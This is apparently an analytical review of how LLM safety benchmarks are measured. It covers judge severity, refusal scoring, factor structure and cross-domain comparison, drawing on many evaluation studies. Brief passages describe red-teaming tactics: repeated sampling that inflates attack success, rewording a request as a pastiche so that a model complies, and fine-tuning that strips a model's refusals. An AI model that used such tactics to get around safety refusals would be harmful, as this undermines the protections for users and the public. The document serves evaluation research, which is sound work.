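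The drop on MMLU is evidence against a judge that was lenient about everything. It doesn't rule out leniency on the safety items, since the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark. The questions about AI, which served as a control, showed a difference close to zero, but with ten items the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points. Some of the MMLU drop came from three faulty conversions that still referred to the missing options. Removing them reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly. Gringras suggests having people regrade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, which would be a stronger test of the judge.

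The effect on sycophancy also depended on the model. Without answer options, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, but GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so GPT-5.2 ranked first with options and Opus ranked first without them. The five models' increases ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 in log-odds, so no single correction for format could put them all on the same scale.

The answer format can change without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tested a system that splits each question into parts, has separate copies of the model answer them, and combines the results into a final choice. The copies usually didn't see the answer options, and safety scores across four benchmarks fell by 7.3 points. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA for four models, but none for a fifth, Llama 4. Restoring them also changed the copies' instructions, so the options may not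 account for all of the recovery.

### Refusal detectors and the wording of the judge's instructions

A keyword search is the cheapest way to score refusals. Gringras used one in an earlier version of the study and later replaced it with a language-model judge. On 11,622 answers to XSTest and OR-Bench prompts, the two methods agreed only modestly beyond chance (a kappa of 0.35). The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings:

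- An apparent 14.2-point fall in one of DeepSeek's scores became a 3.6-point rise.
- A 28.6-point collapse in a measure of agreement vanished completely.
- An apparent information leak in 39.3% of the system's internal calls shrank to 4.4%.
- A supposed division of models into three types of safety behaviour became less clear.

Only a reduction in over-refusal stayed nearly the same, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3. A second language model agreed with the judge on about 95% of the answers it checked, though both could make the same errors. Keyword scoring can also create correlations between benchmarks, which is one possible explanation for the third factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

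A language-model judge's verdicts depend on how the evaluator words its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same HarmBench answers from six models under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of answers it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from superficial rewording rather than deliberate changes, such as asking the judge to assess each claim separately.

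Nearly all of this sensitivity was in the copyright domain, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it could move the overall rate by up to 9.9 points, compared with at most 2.7 for the other six domains combined. Zhang suggests that judges disagree about whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful. The earlier finding that copyright needs its own trait on HarmBench might therefore reflect how judges treat borderline answers as well as what models have memorised.

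The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every version of the instructions, but models in the middle often swapped places. Zhang had no human verdicts on the disputed answers and so couldn't tell which version was best.

A good judge should respond when the evaluator deliberately changes the standard. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* with four judges that check whether AI agents have followed a safety policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewriting the instructions in ways that three human annotators had certified as equivalent also changed verdicts, by up to 9.1 percentage points more than rerunning the same instructions did. For a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

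### Giving each judge a severity

Evaluators can estimate how strict each judge is and correct for it. Psychometricians do this for human examiners with a many-facet Rasch model, which adds a term for the judge to the one-parameter equation:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b − s

Here s is the judge's severity. Raising it by one unit lowers an 80% chance of passing to 60%, and a 50% chance to 27%. Adjusting by s on the log-odds scale would therefore correct for a strict judge, but adding a fixed number of percentage points wouldn't. For graded scores, the equation gives the odds of receiving one grade instead of the grade below it, with an extra term for how hard that step is.

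The judges need to grade some of the same answers, because otherwise the data determine only the sum b + s. A crossed design like Khan and Hadfield-Menell's provides this overlap.

The equation also assumes that a judge is equally strict about everything. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested that assumption on nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech with a ten-question survey. The study fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values from a scale built on the ratings of more than 11,000 people. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person did.

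The judge models' strictness varied from question to question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models were especially quick to call a comment hate speech overall, but generally more reluctant to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful rating. All nine models were also more likely to flag comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. This is differential item functioning, with the judges taking the place of the models under test.

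Safety judges seem to have the same problem. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three judges of psychological safety in conversations. Gemini was by far the most lenient, flagging failures in 9.7% of the crisis turns compared with Claude's 30.8%. Whether Claude or GPT-5 was stricter depended on the domain. Claude flagged more unsafe advice (15.3% against 4.1%), but GPT-5 flagged more violations of personal boundaries (28.6% against 19.5%). Giving each judge a single severity could not reproduce that reversal, so the response model would need a term for each combination of judge and domain.

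Judges may also be lenient towards particular models. Gemini gave its own answers an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same answers an average of 3.16. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which had five models rate the harm in medical answers, the most lenient judge had written all the answers. Self-preference can't be separated from general leniency in that design, because the judge never rated another model's answers.

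A judge's correlation with human verdicts doesn't show how severe the judge is, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severities spanned 219 points. Replacing a judge with a newer model from the same company shifted the grades by up to 133 points. If a safety leaderboard changed its judge midway, a shift like this could be mistaken for a change in the models being tested.

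Sunkavalli found that regrading a fixed set of 20 essays would have caught four of the five shifts between versions. Calibrating a judge against 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. It corrected the judge's average severity, but not its disagreements with people about particular essays. To calibrate a privacy judge this way, people would first have to agree on which answers violate privacy, and the benchmarks' differing standards suggest that reaching agreement may be harder than the calibration itself.

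## Why studies disagree about the number of traits

Studies of safety benchmarks disagree about whether one trait can explain models' answers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues report the ten-language MultiJail study and conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional. Stewart and colleagues rejected a single trait for HarmBench, as did Fonseca Rivera and colleagues for a suite of eight benchmarks. The researchers applied different criteria to different prompts and models, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Small samples may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

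### When a dominant factor is not enough

Zhang and colleagues used the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, which measures how far the largest factor outweighs the next, to decide whether to fit a single-trait response model. They required a ratio above 3. It was 7.37 on MultiJail but only 3.31 on XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark, and they call the XSafety result borderline. They also report a Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin value of 0.94 for MultiJail. That statistic measures whether variables have enough in common for factor analysis to be worthwhile, so it can be just as high with three factors as with one.

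For HarmBench and the eight-benchmark suite, the researchers checked whether a single trait could reproduce the correlations between scores, or predict hidden answers as well as several traits could. That is a more demanding standard. The bifactor model shows how a set of tests can have a dominant factor and still fail to meet it. In this model, each test depends on a general factor, G, and on one specific factor, S, which it shares only with similar tests:

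score = gG + sS + e

Here g and s are the test's loadings, e is noise, and the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose nine refusal tests, three each on cybercrime, privacy and copyright, all have g = 0.8 and s = 0.4. Two tests from the same domain correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and two from different domains correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. The first eigenvalue is 6.44 and the second is 0.68, a ratio of 9.5, which is higher than MultiJail's.

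A one-factor model still doesn't fit. Its best fit predicts a correlation of 0.68 for every pair, which is too low within domains and too high between them. RMSEA is 0.22 and CFI is 0.85, well outside the conventional limits of 0.06 and 0.95.

Omega-hierarchical (ωₕ) is the share of the variance in the overall score that comes from the general factor:

ωₕ = (sum of the general loadings)² / (variance of the summed scores)

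In the example, the general loadings add up to 7.2, so the general factor contributes 7.2² = 51.84 to the variance of the summed scores. The specific factors add 1.44 for each domain, or 4.32 in total, and noise adds 1.8. The total variance is therefore 57.96, and ωₕ, the general factor's share of it, is 51.84/57.96 = 0.89. The same arithmetic can break down other scores that a buyer might use.

| Score | General factor | Specific factors | Noise |
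|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine tests | 89% | 7% | 3% |
| Average of the three privacy tests | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Privacy average minus copyright average | 0% | 71% | 29% |

The overall average is a good measure of a model's general tendency to refuse. But it is almost no help in judging whether the model handles privacy better than copyright, because that general tendency cancels out when the two are compared.

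HarmBench would also count as mainly one-dimensional by the rule used for MultiJail. Stewart and colleagues fitted three traits, for direct requests, contextual requests and copyright, and the correlations between them are 0.785, 0.603 and 0.451. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so the first is 3.9 times the second. The comparison is rough because correlations between fitted traits leave out much of the noise in individual answers, but it suggests that the two studies differ more in their standard of proof than in what their data show.

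Some criteria instead find too many factors. Stewart and colleagues also compared HarmBench's eigenvalues with those of random matrices with the same pass rates, and several were larger than chance would produce. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar check on the individual items of their suite, which allowed for as many as 22 components. They treat that number as an upper bound because the method overcounts when there are far fewer models than items. HarmBench has almost five times as many items as the cohort has models, so its extra eigenvalues are weak evidence against a single trait. The tests on hidden answers are stronger evidence.

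### Harmful requests alone or a mixture

Different criteria can't explain the result for the eight-benchmark suite, which would probably fail even the lenient rule. One factor explained 47% of the variance and two together explained 69%, so the first was only about twice as large as the second.

The suite's contents explain the disagreement better. MultiJail consists almost entirely of harmful requests, while the suite also tests over-refusal and truthfulness. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to all the suite's items, that trait was close to refusal strictness. HarmBench loaded on it at 0.92, SORRY-Bench at 0.90 and the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. This trait can't account for truthfulness scores, because the researchers' truthfulness factor is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness.

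The studies also scored answers differently. GPT-5.2 alone scored every MultiJail answer, using the same instructions, whereas the suite combined several kinds of judge. Sharing a judge can make harm domains look more alike than they are, and using different judges can make benchmarks look more distinct than they are. The contrast between the two studies therefore probably overstates how much the behaviours themselves differ.

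Copyright has a similar effect within HarmBench. Without it, only the correlation of 0.785 between direct and contextual requests remains. The eigenvalues are then 1.785 and 0.215, and the ratio rises from 3.9 to 8.3, although removing a variable would usually lower it. The increase fits the earlier finding that a second trait improved predictions only slightly once the copyright prompts were removed. None of MultiJail's 18 harm categories is copyright.

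The MultiJail answers also provide some direct evidence that harm categories matter little. Zhang and colleagues used Yen's Q3 to measure how correlated each pair of prompts remained after accounting for the common trait. The average correlation was 0.027 for prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories. A separate trait for each category should have produced a larger difference, although averaging over so many pairs could hide a trait shared by only a few prompts.

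Another statistic from Zhang and colleagues fits a single trait less well. They ranked the 18 categories by difficulty for each of the 61 configurations, and the rankings agreed only moderately (a Kendall's W of 0.465, where 1 is perfect agreement), which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations' rankings. They use the figure to show that the models weren't just refusing everything. But if one trait explained all the answers and every prompt discriminated equally well, the categories should be in nearly the same order for every model. Unequal discrimination, chance and a few specific traits could each account for part of the disagreement.

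MultiJail cannot measure some traits. For example, an evaluator needs harmless prompts to see whether one model is better than another at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless on their face, but refusing those prompts still counts as a pass.

XSafety covers a broader range of behaviour than MultiJail. For example, one of its 14 categories is goal hijacking, in which a prompt is written to divert a model from its assigned task. This breadth could be one reason for XSafety's lower ratio.

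### The cohort behind the correlations

The correlations used in factor analysis also depend on which models a study includes. The 61 MultiJail configurations come from 16 models, most of them run at four randomness settings.

| Company | Models | Configurations | Unsafe answers per configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% |
| Google | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% |
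| xAI | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% |

xAI's Grok models account for much of the spread. The eight Grok configurations without extended reasoning have an average θ of −0.36, compared with 0.92 for the field. That gap is nearly twice the cohort's standard deviation of 0.70.

A wide spread in general safety makes a single factor look stronger. Suppose a model's score in each domain is its general level plus a domain-specific part with a variance of 1. If V is the variance of the general level, two domains correlate at

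r = V / (V + 1)

With V = 4, the correlation is 0.80. With V = 0.25, it is 0.20, even though the domain-specific differences are the same size. Correlations weaken when a sample covers a narrow range, an effect psychometricians call range restriction. If developers bring all their models to a similar level of refusal, general differences will shrink and domain-specific ones will stand out, so future cohorts could look more multidimensional even with the same prompts.

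A small group of outliers can create a general factor by itself. If eight of 61 configurations were three standard deviations less safe than the rest in every domain, and the domains were unrelated within each group, every pair of domains would still correlate at about 0.51 across the whole cohort. The resulting factor would separate the eight from the others, but it wouldn't help to compare configurations within either group.

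The real data may not be that extreme, but repeating the factor analysis without Grok would be an easy way to check this possibility. Zhang and colleagues refitted their response model to one configuration per model and got nearly the same ranking by θ (a correlation of 0.993), but they don't report a factor analysis for this smaller set.

The spread in models' scores can't explain why Stewart and colleagues rejected a single trait. The closed models in their cohort passed 78% of HarmBench on average and the open-weight models 51%, and a gap that wide should have favoured a single trait.

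A separate problem is that some of the models are closely related. Two settings of the same MultiJail model differ in θ by 0.044 on average, while different models with similar unsafe rates differ by 0.465. For comparing models, the 61 configurations therefore provide little more information than 16 would. The HarmBench cohort also includes closely related models, and Stewart and colleagues call it a convenience sample rather than a random draw from a population.

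Related models can also make extra traits look better supported. If all the models in a family share a quirk, such as copying song lyrics more readily than other models, the analysis may treat it as a trait. Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the individual answers, so when one model's answer was hidden, a closely related model's answer to the same prompt was often visible. Hiding all of one developer's models at a time would be a stronger test. Still, similarity between related models is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in prediction, because the traits Stewart and colleagues prefer follow prompt types they fixed in advance.

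In any cohort, factors describe how models differ from each other. In Sühr and colleagues' earlier study of personality questionnaires, repeated answers from a single model varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures, so the researchers had to create variation by giving the model different personas or fixing its first answer. A correlation of 0.80 between weapons and privacy scores across models may arise simply because developers who put more work into one also put more work into the other. It doesn't mean that training one model to refuse more weapons requests would make it more careful with privacy.

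### Few models and single answers

With so few models, luck strongly affects the estimates for individual prompts. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two halves of their cohort without priors, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. The HarmBench items kept 38%.

Some decline is inevitable, because choosing the highest estimates favours items whose estimates were too high by chance in the first half. Priors, a form of regularisation, reduced the extreme estimates and raised the two shares to 68% and 76%.

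These figures are for fitting a single trait to one benchmark's responses. Fitting several traits is harder, since each item needs a separate loading for each trait. The item-level analysis of the suite used up to about 25,000 parameters to describe the answers of 134 models. That is one reason Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based their main conclusions on a single estimate per model and benchmark. Noise in those estimates lowers the correlations between benchmarks, so the benchmarks may have more in common than the analysis shows.

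The choice of estimation method also matters. The methods that Jiang and colleagues found unreliable with few models are hard to avoid, because the classical alternatives can become impractical on large benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models and used variational inference, a fast approximation that was one of the four methods in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. The MultiJail response model also relies on it, but Zhang and colleagues ran their factor analysis before fitting that model, so the approximation doesn't affect their eigenvalue ratio.

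Randomness in the models' answers can also hide a common trait. Zhang and colleagues simulated answers that depended on one factor, then looked for that factor with principal component analysis. The first component captured only 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty. Because of this result, they collected ten answers to each MultiJail prompt, but they collected only one to each XSafety prompt. XSafety's lower ratio may therefore partly reflect noise rather than a more complicated structure.

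The suite's benchmarks also had one answer per prompt, though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Chance variation might make their first factor look weaker than it is, but it can't easily explain why adding traits improved predictions of the hidden answers. A trait that only fitted noise in the visible answers would not help predict the hidden ones.

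The simulated answers had only one factor, so the simulation shows that ten answers can reveal a common trait, but not whether they would also reveal a second, weaker trait.

### Whether models form a population

Psychometricians usually calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has defined an equivalent population for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few pretrained ones. Researchers also haven't settled whether a model is more like a person or like a population of the characters it can play. New models appear so quickly that any definition may soon be out of date.

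They add that we can't assume measurement invariance between models, meaning that a test measures the same trait in each one. The knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, a developer could raise a model's HarmBench score by training it not to reproduce copyrighted text, without changing how it responds to ransomware requests.

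Stewart and colleagues make related concessions about their own methods. They say that when language models share lineages, a good predictive fit isn't enough to show that a response model has recovered the right parameters. They draw this point from a 2026 article by Preston Botter, one of their co-authors, on eight open problems in treating language-model benchmarks as measurement systems. They also leave open whether anchor selection and uncertainty estimates work for small groups of related models.

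One reply is to limit the claim, as Stewart and colleagues do by presenting their results as facts about one release of the HELM Safety leaderboard, not about every possible set of models. That is enough for a buyer choosing between models on the leaderboard, but not for a developer who wants to know whether next year's model will have the same structure.

The objection is also stronger against some conclusions than others. The claim that a benchmark measures one trait in all models must hold for every group of models, so a single well-established exception refutes it. The HarmBench result can therefore undermine such a claim without a representative sample, provided the estimates are sound. The MultiJail result can't establish the claim, because another cohort might differ.

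Another reply is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring a trait. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning by giving researchers a common way to rank methods. In image recognition, rankings stayed much the same when researchers rebuilt the test sets, although the accuracy figures changed. But Sühr and colleagues say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and commercial language models are trained on different data.

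Researchers can also test models in ways they can't test people. They can change a prompt and give it to the same model again, or train several copies of a model on different data. Sühr and colleagues see this as an advantage over the human sciences. Such experiments would make conclusions about traits depend less on which models happened to be available.

### Evidence from inside the models

Zhang and colleagues say that research on models' internals independently supports their finding of a single trait. They cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who traced refusal to a single "direction", a pattern that can be present to a greater or lesser degree in the numbers a language model uses to represent text. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2026), who reported that this direction carries over between languages. However, Zhang and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025) and Wollschläger and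 colleagues (2026) for additional, weaker directions, and suggest that these could explain remaining differences between types of harm.

A single refusal direction would make it plausible that refusals on different topics share a mechanism, and would help explain why refusal scores correlate so strongly when all the prompts are harmful requests. But the number of mechanisms inside a model need not match the number of traits on which models differ. If every model has one refusal mechanism but different models are good at recognising different harms, several traits will be needed to explain their scores. One trait may be enough, however, if each model has several mechanisms that developers strengthen together during training.

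The internal evidence also doesn't cover everything that safety benchmarks reward. A model may avoid reproducing a copyrighted text without refusing, because it never memorised the text. Truthful answers often don't involve refusal either. The extra traits found in HarmBench and the eight-benchmark suite could therefore exist even if a single mechanism produced every refusal.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by training copies of one model to refuse more requests in a single harm domain, then testing them in the others. If refusals rose by a similar amount in every domain, that would be more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than correlations between different companies' models. The test would also need harmless prompts, to distinguish better recognition of harm from a general increase in caution.

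## Telling a real difference in behaviour from a flaw in the items

A low score in one harm domain can reflect how a model behaves, or how someone wrote and scored the prompts. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models' scores across the harm categories of the WildGuard safety test. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three others, and the paper treats gaps like these as evidence that safety training doesn't generalise beyond the risks it targets. That may be right, but the three low-scoring categories might contain harder prompts. Grok 3's successor narrowed the gaps, which fits either explanation, because a model that refuses more in general would improve most where scores were lowest.

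### What a comparison between domains assumes

Someone might conclude from the opening example (50% on privacy, 86% on cybercrime) that the model is less safe on privacy. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The prompts in the two domains are equally demanding.
2. The judge is equally strict in both.
3. Both sets of prompts call on the same trait.
4. The prompts represent their domains.

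**Equal demand** is hard to defend because few benchmark makers grade their prompts by severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 safety benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Some prompts labelled harmful are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined ten prompts about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported attack success above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Experts who rate prompts without seeing any model's results could catch such problems.

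**Equal strictness** doesn't follow from using one judge with one set of instructions. A judge can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two errors combine:

expected harmful rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose half the answers in each domain are harmful. If the judge flags 76% of the harmful cybercrime answers and 16% of the harmless ones, it will report a harmful rate of 46%. If it flags 90% and 30% for privacy, it will report 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both domains, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal that its errors caused the 14-point gap. To rule this out, people need to grade a sample of answers from each domain and estimate both error rates separately.

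Two domains measure the same trait if they measure one kind of tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, even if its level differs between them. If the level also had to be the same, equally demanding prompts with equally strict scoring would have equal pass rates, and there would be no gap to explain. But something else may drive the scores in one domain, as memorised text probably does for copyright. *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes* (Davison, Chung and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to test for this, using a bifactor model in which each item depends equally strongly on the general factor and on its domain's specific factor. An AI model's level in a domain is the sum of the two factors. If the bifactor model fits the data, a one-unit difference means the same thing in every domain.

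**Representation** is doubtful because researchers often use whatever prompts are at hand. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of language-model benchmarks relied entirely on convenience samples and another 27.0% relied on them in part, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. For example, a benchmark's privacy prompts might all ask for home addresses, even if users more often want to read a partner's messages. Evaluators could address this by sampling from a defined range of requests, or by checking whether the same gap appears with independently written prompts. This is particularly important for privacy, where Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that different benchmarks ranked models very differently.

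Even representative samples don't show which domain will produce more harm in use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about 2% of self-harm prompts and 15% of sexual-content prompts. Because sexual requests were over 100 times as common as self-harm requests, the formula implies that roughly 800 times as many of them would go unrefused.

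### Why the answers can't settle it

No amount of response data can show whether the privacy prompts are harder or all the models are weaker on privacy. To see why, give each model its own trait level θ in each domain. The two-parameter response model for a privacy prompt is then

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Suppose every privacy prompt is harder by a constant c. Replacing b with b + c gives

a(θ − (b + c)) = a(θ − b − c)

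Now suppose that the prompts keep their original difficulty but every model's privacy level is lower by c:

a((θ − c) − b) = a(θ − b − c)

The two explanations, a real difference in behaviour and a flaw in the items, predict the same probability for every answer, so adding more models, prompts or repeated runs can't show which is right.

Wallin and Huang give essentially this derivation for groups of test takers, where a sound anchor item is enough to link the groups' scales. Privacy and cybercrime share no prompts that could serve as anchors, so their scales have to be linked some other way.

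Analysts often set the cohort's average to zero on every trait, which hides the problem. Davison and colleagues point out that using standardised scores to compare two traits assumes that the population has the same true average and spread on both. A model with a privacy θ of −1 is less safe on privacy than most of the cohort, but it may still be safer on privacy than on cybercrime. Davison and colleagues describe a student who was considering engineering until he scored higher in reading and writing than in mathematics on a preliminary college admission test. He later chose medicine, but his comparison was valid only if the two scores had the same unit and the same zero point.

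*Dual Optimal* (2026) takes the opposite view. It scores the same models' answers to the same questions on four dimensions, and argues that this shared pool is enough to make the scales directly comparable. Psychometricians use shared test takers to link two tests, but the method assumes that a person has the same trait level on both. An evaluator can't assume that a model is equally safe in two domains, because that is what they want to find out. The derivation above also holds when every model answers every prompt.

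Differences between models are a different matter. For models A and B, consider

(θ(A, privacy) − θ(B, privacy)) − (θ(A, cybercrime) − θ(B, cybercrime))

Lowering both models' privacy levels by c leaves this quantity unchanged. In the opening example, model A passed 86% of the cybercrime prompts and 50% of the privacy prompts, while model B passed 60% and 76%. In log-odds, A leads by 1.41 on cybercrime and trails by 1.15 on privacy. A buyer can therefore say that A is weaker than B on privacy and stronger on cybercrime without knowing which domain is harder.

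If A had led in both domains, comparing the sizes of its leads would also have required equal units across the domains. The contrast doesn't show whether A is unusually weak on privacy or B is unusually strong. It could also come from a judge that grades A's privacy answers more harshly than B's, so identifying a difference statistically doesn't establish its cause.

### Evidence from outside the response matrix

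Expert ratings can supply the missing information about difficulty, but they need to cover more than severity. Ransomware may do more damage than a leaked home address, yet a request for ransomware may be easier to refuse because the harm is obvious. Experts should also rate how clearly each prompt reveals its purpose. Some of them need to rate both domains, since a privacy lawyer and a security engineer may use the same five-point scale differently.

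The most direct test for a suspected flaw in particular prompts is to repair them and run the same models again. Reviewers might correct a mistranslation or replace the borderline political prompts with clear violations. If the gap closes, the original prompts probably caused it. The evaluator should also make similar edits to some sound prompts, because any rewording can change a model's answers. If the gap remains, the test rules out only the repaired flaw.

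Matched prompts keep the form of the request the same and change the harm domain. Two prompts might ask for a deceptive email of the same length and tone, one to obtain someone's home address and the other to make them open an infected attachment. If a model refuses only the second, the format of the request can't be the reason. But the harms may still differ in severity, so matching reduces the need for expert judgement but doesn't remove it.

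### Training on one domain and testing the others

Researchers can also train a model on one domain and see whether its behaviour changes in others. This tests whether the same tendency underlies the model's behaviour across domains, though it doesn't put the domains on a common scale. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful and trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many domains for some copies, only harassment for others, and only illegal activities for the rest.

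They repeated each kind of training with four sets of ethical principles guiding the safe answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers on 240 HarmBench prompts, averaged over the four versions.

| Domain tested | Before safety training | Trained on many domains | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological harm | 98% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
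| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Illegal activities | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| General harm | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |

Training on harassment cut harmful answers about chemical or biological harm from 98% to 39%, even though the researchers had removed harassment prompts with any chemical or biological content. This is good evidence of a tendency shared across the two domains. Training on many domains cut the figure to 10%, so the transfer from harassment was incomplete. Some of the gap between 39% and 10% may be specific to chemical and biological harm, or harassment examples may be less effective at teaching refusal.

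On chemical and biological prompts, training on illegal activities did about as well as broad training, but the two domains may overlap. The researchers screened the illegal-activity examples only for misinformation, and one of their chemical and biological test prompts asks where to buy party drugs. Overlap is less of a concern for the misinformation result, where harmful answers fell from 91% to 20%, though the rate after training ranged from 13% to 29% depending on the ethical principles used.

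The experiment used only one small model. HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from general caution. Most of the trained copies still gave clear opinions on a separate set of ethical statements, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. Del Pinal and colleagues left out HarmBench's copyright prompts because even their broadly trained models did badly on them, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to copyright, the domain with the strongest evidence for a separate trait.

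In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) weakened refusals in one domain at a time in two small models, with more mixed results. After they weakened refusals on cybersecurity, refusals on privacy stayed at 28% in one model and 32% in the other, while refusals on a general "safety" set fell from 94% to 64% and from 98% to 91%. Weakening refusals on the general set lowered them in every other domain, including privacy (to 9.5% and 25%). Since privacy refusals could fall, their stability after the cybersecurity change suggests that the two domains are partly separate.

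Experiments on models' internal workings also point to a mixture of shared and specific parts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found parameters that supported harmful answers in one domain and set them to zero. Harmful output also fell substantially in other domains, even though they had excluded prompts that belonged to both the original domain and the one being tested. They ran this test with refusal disabled, so it concerns the ability to produce harmful answers rather than the tendency to refuse.

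*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) looked at what remains of a model's internal signal for a harm category after removing its overlap with general harmfulness. The remainder could still trigger refusals, though the effect varied across the three models tested.

The same kind of experiment works for languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, safety training in 44 languages reduced attack success in 16 untrained languages to nearly the level in the trained ones.

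All such experiments need a control, because narrow training can change a model's behaviour whatever the training data contains. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that even training on secure code can make a model somewhat less aligned. It therefore compares training on insecure code with otherwise similar training on secure code. A study of transfer between harm domains could use harmless examples from the training domain as its control.

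### When attack success rates are comparable

Researchers often report safety as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. To meet this condition, evaluators must define success and the attackers' goals and resources, then check that a comparison on those terms would support the intended claim. Measurement validity means that the prompts and judge measure those quantities accurately. The political prompts and the judge with unequal error rates both violate this second condition.

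One of their examples shows how coherence can fail. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for another. For the 89%, the researchers generated 392 answers to each prompt and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the 31%, they generated one answer. If each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

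1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the prompts. Because repeated attempts can produce a harmful answer even when the prompt is unchanged, a comparison between privacy and cybercrime is unreliable if the attacker gets more attempts in one domain.

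### Tendencies and guarantees

A model might refuse a request in every ordinary wording but comply when someone rewrites it as a strange literary pastiche. An evaluator can disregard that result for some claims about the model but not others.

If the claim is that this model tends to refuse more than another, the pastiche is one wording among many. It may deserve little weight if hardly anyone writes that way, and its effect is noise if it is equally likely to lower either model's score. But if pastiche consistently lowers one model's score more, dropping it will favour that model. An evaluator who chooses which prompts to drop after seeing the results could choose which model wins, so evaluators should set the exclusion rules before they see the results.

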